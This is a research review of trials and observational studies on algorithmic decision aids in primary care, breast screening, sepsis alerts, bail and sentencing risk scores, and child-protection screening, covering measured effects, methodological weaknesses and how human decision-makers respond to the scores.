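*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). These figures imply that about 49% of visits had a treatment error with the tool, compared with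 about 57% without it.

These results have two weaknesses. Pairs of physicians who reviewed the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether there was an error. The reviewers also saw only the written record, and the tool prompted clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. The largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in recording the patient's history and examination.

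When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Better records without fewer treatment failures

A second trial at Penda, from April to July 2025, used patients' health as the main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and analyzed data from 9,347 patients. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

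Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and one clinic contributed 585 patients to the comparison group and 90 to the group with the tool. After adjusting for these differences, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

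The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Failure was rarer than the researchers expected, which made small effects hard to detect. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as death or hospital admission.

As in the first study, the records improved. Reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But several specific practices did not clearly change, including correct use of antibiotics, treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children. This supports the suspicion that the tool improved notes more than care, though some comparisons involved few patients.

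Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a sign of a possible heart defect in an infant. She said she would have missed the problem without AI Consult's help, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. An untreated heart defect might not count as a treatment failure within two weeks, so the trial could easily have missed this kind of benefit. One clinician's account cannot show how often this happens.

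### Sepsis alerts and response protocols

Hospitals can link an alert more closely to an action by telling staff exactly what to do when it sounds. A sepsis protocol, for example, might require a nurse to examine the patient and call a doctor. Liu and colleagues cite one early-warning system that increased treatment and another that appeared to reduce deaths, though the evidence on deaths comes only from before-and-after comparisons.

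A trial that randomized wards would also have to separate the effect of the alert from that of the protocol. If wards with both did better than wards with neither, the hospital would not know whether it needed the algorithm or only a clear rule about what to do for patients who look seriously ill.

### Breast screening in Sweden

When a radiologist sees something suspicious on a mammogram, the clinic follows a well-established procedure. It calls the woman back for more tests, and doctors treat any cancer they find. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested using AI to decide whether a mammogram needed one reader or two and to help radiologists detect suspicious areas.

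The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis included 53,043 women who had AI-supported screening and 52,872 who had standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result met that standard. The trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography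 screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% reduction as established.

The trial gives stronger evidence on detection. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

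Finding more cancers is useful only if earlier treatment helps the women. Based on the published rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the 80 or so extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening. Some would have been harder to treat by then, while others might never have caused harm, so treating them was unnecessary. The detection rate was higher for invasive cancers but not for those confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which makes unnecessary treatment less of a concern. The results do not include deaths.

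The saving in radiologists' time does not depend on this question. A clinic with too few radiologists could use the system to screen the same number of women, apparently without missing more cancers. This is a different kind of success from the one the Swiss job centers wanted, because here the AI took over part of the work of experts who already knew what to do with the result, and nobody had to persuade them to choose a different action.

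### What workers need in order to act

The Penda tool had little room to improve outcomes. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without it, so even perfect advice could have helped only about 20 in every 1,000. Better detection had more room to help in breast screening, where the standard method missed about a quarter of cancers. Universities also had plenty of room for improvement, since 30% of the students in the MAAPS trial did not graduate within six years, although meeting with an adviser cannot solve every problem that makes students leave.

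A separate Georgia State program monitors the accounts of students who owe the university money and automatically pays up to $2,500 to clear their balance so that they can stay enrolled. Ithaka S+R's evaluation suggests that this helped students graduate sooner. The program uses data to find students with a specific problem and then fixes it, as in the earlier example of giving overworked students money instead of tutoring.

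Advice also has to arrive before the decision. Penda first considered having the tool check the notes when a clinician sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to reverse it. Penda therefore made the tool run whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes. Some clinicians still wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit. Penda also cut the tool's average response time to less than three seconds.

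Coaching and social pressure probably increased compliance as well. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and not statistically significant. Penda then appointed respected clinicians to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20% among clinicians with the tool. It stayed near 40% among the others, for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. The reductions in errors were larger in this second period. Penda had also made the tool faster by then, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

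The 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Better compliance might have produced a larger effect on patients, but the 2025 study had more active coaching and found no significant effect either.

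Rewarding workers for following a tool's advice can do harm when the tool is wrong. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where a red alert about treatment remained unresolved. They found no significant error in the other 32%, so a clinician who changed the treatment just to clear the alert could have made it worse. An agency that wants workers to take advice seriously could instead review a sample of the cases where they rejected it, and give credit for rejecting bad advice as well as following good advice.

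## Observational studies of tools already in use

Most of the courts and agencies that use risk scores adopted them without a randomized trial. Researchers study the effects of these scores by looking for circumstances that resemble a trial, such as a rollout date, a cutoff in the scores or a computer fault. These studies often cover more places and longer periods than randomized trials do. Their weakness is that cases were not randomly assigned to get a score.

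### Scores that arrive with a larger reform

In January 2017, courts across New Jersey began using the PSA, the tool tested in Dane County. The same reform nearly ended cash bail, introduced pretrial supervision and set deadlines for bringing cases to court. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, also adopted the PSA as part of a wider change in bail policy. Comparing either place before and after can show the combined effect of the changes but can't isolate the effect of the score, because no group of defendants got the score without the other changes.

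This problem affects the literature as a whole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts and conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower.

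Cutting the odds by 37% would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. The serious risk of bias in more than half of the 22 studies is a better reason for doubt than the size of the reductions. The 2026 review is also not exhaustive, because it relied on targeted searches and its authors' own knowledge of the field.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

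Kentucky passed its own package in 2011 with House Bill 463, the law mentioned earlier that requires judges to give a reason for an override. The bill, about 150 pages long, directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, required judges to consider a risk score they had previously been free to ignore, and recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tries to separate the effect of that recommendation from everything else.

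Kentucky was a good place to study this because the law did not change how officials calculated the score. They gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, but on the telephone they told the judge only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The recommendation to release defendants without money bail was a policy choice added to these levels. It covered about 90% of cases, although judges had previously released only 32% of defendants this way. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

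Albright studied about 131,000 cases, leaving out offenses for which police were supposed to stop making arrests. After the law took effect, the rate of release without money bail rose about 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk defendants than among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. The rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants had been 31%.

A second comparison covers only defendants right around the cutoff. Before the law, judges released defendants just below it (13 points) without money bail 6.5 percentage points more often than those just above it (14 points), partly because judges heard "moderate" for the first group and "high" for the second. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is an estimate of what the recommendation added. This is a rise of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants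 with 14 points who were released without money bail.

Some of that increase could have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. Albright checked this at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. After the law, being labeled low instead of moderate raised the chance of release without money bail by 9.9 percentage points. Before the law, the effect was about two points smaller, which suggests judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the increase from the recommendation itself is 30% to 40%.

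The main weakness is that Albright had less than three months of records from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its scoring formula in March 2011. But another check supports the same conclusion. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points among people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors, and a judge could see that these defendants were low-risk without an algorithm.

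Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because a judge who followed it can point to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. The results make it unlikely that the recommendation worked by informing judges about risk. But judges may instead have been obeying the legislature, or avoiding the small effort of stating a reason.

Evidence from bail judges facing elections gives the blame explanation some support. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges in competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterward. Following the recommendations more often did little to reduce misconduct before trial.

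The Kentucky study helps interpret the PSA trials, where judges received the scores and the recommendation together. In Utah, judges released more people without cash bail when they had the PSA, and the recommendation might have led them to do so even if they learned nothing new from the scores. A court that wants more lenient decisions may therefore need a clear default recommendation more than it needs a more accurate forecast.

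The effect on who went to jail was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of Kentucky defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. Presumably many of the people released without bail would otherwise have paid for their release. The change in bail decisions also faded. According to The Intercept (2020), release without bail rose by 13 points at first, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by 2016. Kentucky replaced its scoring formula in the meantime, so some of the decline could be due to the new formula.

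The Intercept also gives an example of a forecast that depends on what help is available. Kentucky's tool counted the lack of a permanent address as a sign that someone would miss court. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Kentucky site of the Bail Project, a charity, said her homeless clients returned to court when the organization helped them. Her account is not a controlled comparison, but if she is right, the lack of an address identified people who needed help getting to court, and the tool counted it towards stricter treatment.

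### Judges with aims of their own

Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. It recommended that judges consider an alternative to incarceration for offenders with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentencing before and after the change. Judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to offenders with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But the researchers could not detect any fall in incarceration or any gain in public safety.

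Dane County's trial had a similar result, with decisions moving in both directions and outcomes staying the same. Evidence from Virginia suggests another possible reason for such results. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher risk scores, but judges systematically treated them leniently. A judge who considers a 20-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old is pursuing an aim that the tool leaves out, and has not necessarily misjudged the risk. Many Swiss caseworkers were also pursuing aims outside their tool when they ignored its recommendations.

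Some departures are harder to justify. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia's judges also deviated from the recommendations by race, giving Black offenders longer sentences. Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and require cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for White defendants and as a warning for Black ones.

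Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had followed every recommendation. They found a trade-off in which sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. This is less certain than the main result, because it assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score. Virginia was also moving away from full compliance. In the 2019 version of the paper, the researchers found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

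Bail decisions offer a cleaner test of overrides, because by law judges must generally consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in one US city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

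Judges who override an algorithm at random do harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose the people an algorithm would release have a 15% chance of misconduct on average, and the people it would detain have a 40% chance. A judge picks ten people at random from each group, jails the first ten and releases the second ten. The number of people in jail stays the same, but misconduct rises by 2.5 cases on average, because jailing the first ten prevents 1.5 cases and releasing the second ten allows four. To beat the algorithm, a judge must know enough to pick out the unusually dangerous people in the first group and the unusually safe people in the second.

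About one judge in ten managed this. The researchers collected extra details from case reports to find out how. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good sign of misconduct. The study included only 62 judges, so these patterns are suggestive at best.

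The finding seems to conflict with Dane County's interim results, in which a judge did better than the PSA, but those results came from one judge and a harsh local framework. Both results are consistent with the view that a few judges add useful information and most do not.

Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This is lower than the 90% figure, but it is a minimum and covers judges' decisions in general, while the 90% figure covers only cases in which judges rejected an algorithm's advice. Neither figure shows that a court should ban overrides, because a ban would also stop the judges who use them well. A court could instead measure each judge's record and give the judges the results.

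### Racial gaps in child protection

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Call screeners review a report of suspected neglect and then run the tool, which scores the family from 1 to 20 on the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years. If the score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor agrees to screen the report out. Larimer County pushed its teams less strongly, showing them a score but setting no default.

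Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Before it, screeners chose to investigate reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving White children. Afterward, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. In the simplest comparison, the investigation rate fell by about four points for Black children and hardly changed for White children. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

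The change was largest among reports with the highest scores, where the gap shrank by about 65%. Investigations in this group increased, as the default was meant to achieve, and the evidence suggests that many of the added cases were high-risk White families whom screeners had previously screened out. This might appeal to someone who wants equal treatment but not to someone who thinks the county investigates too many families.

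The tool may also have affected removals from home, even though investigators never see the score. The gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.9 points, or about half. To check for a wider trend, the researchers used a comparison group of abuse reports that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Relative to this group, the gap shrank by 1.7 points, but the reduction was significant only at the 10% level.

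All these estimates assume that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. Anything else that affected Black and White families differently after 2016, such as the opioid crisis or another effort to reduce disparities, could distort the estimates. The researchers adjusted for the type of allegation, including drug use, and found no consistent trend before 2016. However, the overall gap in investigations fell sharply when the tool was introduced, then widened over the following years. Only the reduction among the highest-scoring families lasted, so the default probably had a larger effect than the score.

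Rittenhouse and colleagues also argue that decisions improved for both groups. The share of reports that screeners rejected but that ended in a removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. This measure is bound to improve when a default sends more high-scoring families to investigation, because fewer of those families are screened out. The slight fall in the share of reports that led to an investigation but no removal is more persuasive, but that share rose among the families with the highest scores. Both measures also depend on the county's own decisions about removal, so the hospital records in the Larimer trial were a more independent test.

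Two of the paper's three authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, built the Allegheny tool under contract and still work with the county. They disclose this, along with interests in a company that sells data consulting. An earlier evaluation that the county commissioned from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince gives some outside support. It followed cases for 17 months and suggested that the tool made screening more accurate, particularly for White children, though the evaluation had limited power to detect effects.

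A much larger study found smaller effects. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties adopted risk scores. These counties used the scores during investigations, not to decide whether to start them. The number of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1%. Confirmations fell among Black and Hispanic children and among those at low risk, but rose among high-risk children, many of whose families depended on public assistance.

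The scores were partly meant to reduce later confirmations of maltreatment, but they did not. In Northampton County, by contrast, later reports fell when supervisors had the score. The results may differ because of the stage at which staff used the score, the services available or the outcome each study measured. Eiermann found that effects varied between counties, so a good result in one county does not reliably predict the result in another.

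Eiermann's study also cannot show whether a tool's risk flag or the reviews that follow it changed the result. The most widely used of these tools flags any child with a predicted risk above 50%, and a flag usually leads the caseworker to review the file in depth and a supervisor to review it separately. A county could order the same reviews for cases chosen in some other way.

### When the score is wrong

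For a time, a technical fault in Allegheny County's tool caused it to show some screeners incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether screeners could recognize a bad score. They compared the screeners' decisions with the correct scores, which they could calculate afterward. Screeners' decisions had moved closer to the tool's advice after the county introduced the tool, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when rejecting the advice required a supervisor's approval.

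The screeners had some advantages over the bail judges. They had heard the new allegation, which the tool does not use, and they could look up most of the records behind the score. If a family's file was nearly empty and the score was 18, they had reason to doubt the score.

Still, this was a mild test. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports and that the displayed score was generally close to the correct one. Staff might do worse if the errors were hidden in the records themselves, such as a false allegation from another agency. The study shows that screeners gave less weight to wrong scores, but not that children were safer as a result. The evaluation was also not entirely independent, because Chouldechova had worked with the tool's developers on an earlier account of its design.

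### A score that was available only in the morning

In December 2021, a large county in the western United States introduced a similar tool for its child-protection teams. Because of a limitation in the county's software, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this difference to estimate the tool's effect.

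The researchers report that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some other families from a formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment. There was no clear change for high-risk families. The effects faded, even though teams consulted the score more over time. The researchers suggest that staff had either absorbed the tool's lessons or learned to disregard it.

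The design would be convincing if morning and afternoon meetings were otherwise alike. After the tool arrived, teams investigated 48% of the families discussed in the morning and 37% of those discussed in the afternoon, though both groups had the same average score. The tool could have caused this difference, but morning teams might always have investigated more. Checking would require knowing which reports went to morning meetings before December 2021, and the county's time records were too unreliable for that. The abstract describes a before-and-after comparison of the two sessions, but the paper's discussion of its limitations says this comparison was impossible.

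Another set of results compares cases in which teams consulted the tool with cases in which they did not:

| Outcome | Tool not consulted | Tool consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Family investigated | 39% | 46% |
| Child reported again within two years | 51% | 56% |
| Child removed within 75 days | 0.13% | 0.36% |
| Child removed within two years | 1.7% | 2.1% |

Teams could choose whether to look at the score, and they may have looked more often when a case worried them. The table therefore can't show that the tool caused more removals. The paper also reports that children were about three percentage points less likely to be reported again when teams used the tool. Because these results point in opposite directions, the study is weak evidence for either a benefit or a harm.

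Haim and Vaithianathan also conclude that a simple rule based on the score would have predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. This comparison favors the tool, because developers trained it to predict removal, while the teams were deciding whether an allegation met the legal standard for an investigation. A team could rightly investigate an allegation about a child who never needed to leave home.

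The county's display also allowed a small test of Albright's finding. It colored scores on a scale from green to red, but the county did not attach a recommendation to any color. The researchers compared families just on either side of each color change and found more investigations at the step from "high" to "very high". Most of the other steps made no difference, and the step from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly reduced investigations. Colors apparently influence decisions much less than a legislature's advice does.

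### Dropout labels and school-level information

Wisconsin's dropout system allows a cleaner comparison, between students on either side of the cutoff separating the "moderate" and "high risk" labels. But even with nearly a decade of records from the whole state, Perdomo and colleagues could not establish that the "high risk" label helped students graduate.

They also found that the state could have directed help about as efficiently without individual scores, using only information about students' schools and districts. Students who were likely to drop out tended to be in the same schools and districts, and much of the information in a student's score was therefore about where that student went to school.

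An invented example shows how this can happen. A district has ten schools with 100 ninth-graders each. At two of the schools, 40 of the ninth-graders will fail to graduate. At each of the other eight, five will. A program with 200 places that takes every ninth-grader at the first two schools reaches 80 of the district's 120 future dropouts without scoring anyone. With a perfect forecast, the program could reach all 120. But if a real score distinguishes well between schools but poorly between classmates, most of the students it selects will come from the same two schools anyway.

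Helping whole schools would also avoid labeling individual students, but it would miss the 40 students in the other eight schools, and it would waste places if the help were expensive and most classmates did not need it. School-level targeting suits remedies such as smaller classes or extra counselors better than it suits paying a family's overdue rent.

### Sepsis alerts before and after

Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis warning model, one of the best-known medical risk scores, before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. Epic included the model in the software that many US hospitals use for patient records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against records from the University of Michigan's hospital. About 7% of patients had sepsis. The model missed 67% of them, even though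 it would have flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients. Only about one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis.

A later study at Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that timing was also a problem. The model's AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.53, barely better than chance, using scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and warnings based on those signs give doctors little new information.

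Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. The 67% figure comes from an early version at one hospital, so it doesn't describe every Epic model in use now. Neither Michigan study shows whether patients did better or worse in hospitals that turned the alerts on.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluates COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, using data on 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments. After the hospitals began sending the model's alerts to nurses, deaths in the hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, a relative reduction of 17%. The share of patients who got the full set of recommended treatments rose by five percentage points. This is the kind of evidence the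 argument for interventions needs, because it measures how care and survival changed after the alerts began.

But the study compares nearly two years before the alerts began, including waves of COVID-19, with less than five months after. The researchers adjusted for earlier trends but could not rule out some other improvement in the same months. Several of them had also developed the model.

The alerts could also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. Suppose 12 of every 100 patients with recognized sepsis die, and the alerts lead doctors to recognize ten more patients with milder sepsis who would have survived anyway. The death rate would fall from 12% to about 11%, even though the alerts saved no one. A trial could avoid this problem by assigning the alerts at random and counting deaths among everyone who came to the emergency department.

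## How caseworkers and other decision-makers respond to scores

In Douglas County, Colorado, child-protection teams that disagreed with a risk score usually kept their decision and attributed the disagreement to information unavailable to the tool. Eiermann and colleagues found this in word-for-word transcripts of the teams' meetings. The recordings come from the randomized trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who also worked on the transcripts. The transcripts can help explain the trial's modest effects, but they are not evidence from a second county.

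### Inside the screening meeting

The county recorded 52 meetings soon after it introduced the tool. Researchers could transcribe 41 of them, in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams, chosen at random, had access to a score from 1 to 20. These teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, reached a provisional decision, and only then opened the score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report.

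If the score matched the team's provisional decision, the team moved on. The researchers found no instance of a caseworker questioning a matching score.

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the caseworkers. One team that could not decide what to do about a complicated report opened the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". But the screen also showed, for each score, the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The chance was less than 5% for scores below 9, so the 8 meant that removal was unlikely. Even a 20 meant only a 35% chance. In the transcripts, caseworkers discussed the scores but never these percentages.

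When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they looked for the tool's mistake. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' substance use were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another caseworker correctly pointed out that a child's recent injury could not have raised the score, because the tool used only past records. Other explanations were wrong, as when caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score even though the model did not include criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

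A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a team had screened out an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered whether a child's cuts could have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to contact colleagues who were already looking into the family. Only some of the 207 reports had a score, so the rate was higher than two in 207, but still low.

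Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, and treat this as confirmation that scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The confirmation is weak because the 95% confidence interval is consistent with the odds of an investigation falling by about 60% or rising by almost 80% as the score goes from 5 to 15. The trial's more informative comparison, between teams with and without scores, suggested that teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk children. Baron and colleagues similarly found that the score mattered mainly for the children at highest risk in Northampton County.

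Opening the score last may also have limited its use. Grimon and Mills think the score helped teams in Larimer County by giving them a quicker way to take in a family's history, but a team that has already finished its discussion cannot use it that way.

### What call screeners wanted besides a number

In 2021, researchers spent two weeks visiting the call screening office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners had used a scoring tool for about five years. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes what nine screeners and four supervisors did and said. These workers tended to disregard middle scores, those from 10 to 14. Several found the score useful when they were undecided, and one thought it could correct her own bias when a caller complained about a dirty house.

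The screeners mostly judged the score against what they knew about the case. They believed that each new report raised a family's score, and that parents in a custody dispute could therefore raise it by repeatedly reporting each other. In one case, workers rejected a high score because it seemed to depend on a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Such checks may explain why screeners did not follow many of the wrong scores the tool produced during a technical fault. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that experience made workers better at compensating for those errors.

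Allegheny County publishes technical documents about the tool but told its workers little, because administrators feared that workers would manipulate the inputs. Workers tried to learn how the tool worked by guessing scores before opening them, or by running it with and without a particular relative. Their theories were often right, but they thought, for example, that reports with more people got higher scores, when additional children lowered the score. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 when she ran the tool again with no apparent change to the inputs.

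Workers asked for the main reasons behind a score and for the contribution of each family member. One wanted to remove facts she knew to be irrelevant and see how the score changed. Some wanted help justifying a decision to the caseworkers who would investigate the family without seeing the score. They also wanted a serious response when they reported a mistake, but several said that administrators usually explained why the score was right.

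Some screeners objected that the tool predicted whether a child would be removed within two years, while they were deciding whether the child was safe now. One noted that the county's involvement must raise the chance of removal, because only the county can remove a child. This resembles the objection that a score mixes a family's risk with the effects of officials' past decisions.

Workers mostly asked for help understanding the score, though, not for an estimate of what an investigation would achieve. The interviews are therefore clearer evidence for designing a tool around the worker's decision than for ranking families by expected benefit. Kawakami and colleagues also cite workshops in which job-placement caseworkers wanted fundamentally different help from the forecasts of long-term unemployment that data scientists were pursuing.

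### Following a score under pressure

Some Allegheny workers went along with high scores they disagreed with because an analytics team discussed in monthly meetings how often workers overrode the tool. Nobody had told them how many overrides were too many. To override the default, workers also had to write an explanation, which they considered a waste of time.

One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. But while they watched, she saw a high score and changed a recommendation from no investigation to investigation, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was not high enough to trigger the county's default. Workers' own accounts are therefore not a reliable measure of how much a tool influences their decisions.

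UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes two states with opposite problems. In one, child-welfare workers had to treat a risk assessment as decisive, which its developers had not intended, and some changed their answers to get the result they thought was right. In the other, most workers didn't really use the assessment. An agency in the first state could have recorded high compliance while learning little about what its workers believed.

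### Workers and the tool's racial gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared Allegheny workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then supplied better data, and the researchers repeated the analysis. The table uses the revised figures from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*:

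| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In the original paper, the gap was 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers with the tool. In both versions, workers' decisions were much less unequal than the tool's recommendations. The size of the difference depends partly on the cutoff. The cutoff of 15 produced one of the largest gaps, but the tool's gap was larger than the workers' at every cutoff the researchers tried.

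The first two rows are nearly the same, so these figures are little evidence that the tool narrowed the workers' own gap. Using a different set of reports, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated a larger reduction of 3.3 points.

Most workers told the researchers they had not been trying to reduce disparities, according to GroupLens' summary of the same name (2022). They thought the tool scored families too high for having long records with public agencies, which Black families more often have. The workers used those records to understand a family's current situation instead of counting them against the family.

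A smaller gap does not mean that the decisions were better. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51% of children, and workers using the tool were correct for 46.5%. With the revised data, the tool was correct for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. They measured accuracy by later removals and repeat reports, both of which depend partly on whether the county investigated.

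### Experiments with risk scores

Most studies of how people use algorithmic advice take place in a laboratory or on a website that pays people for small tasks (*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, 2023). In these settings, researchers can check every answer and change one feature of the advice at a time.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a risk score, presented in several ways. However the score was presented, participants could not judge the accuracy of the algorithm or of their own predictions. They also did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better.

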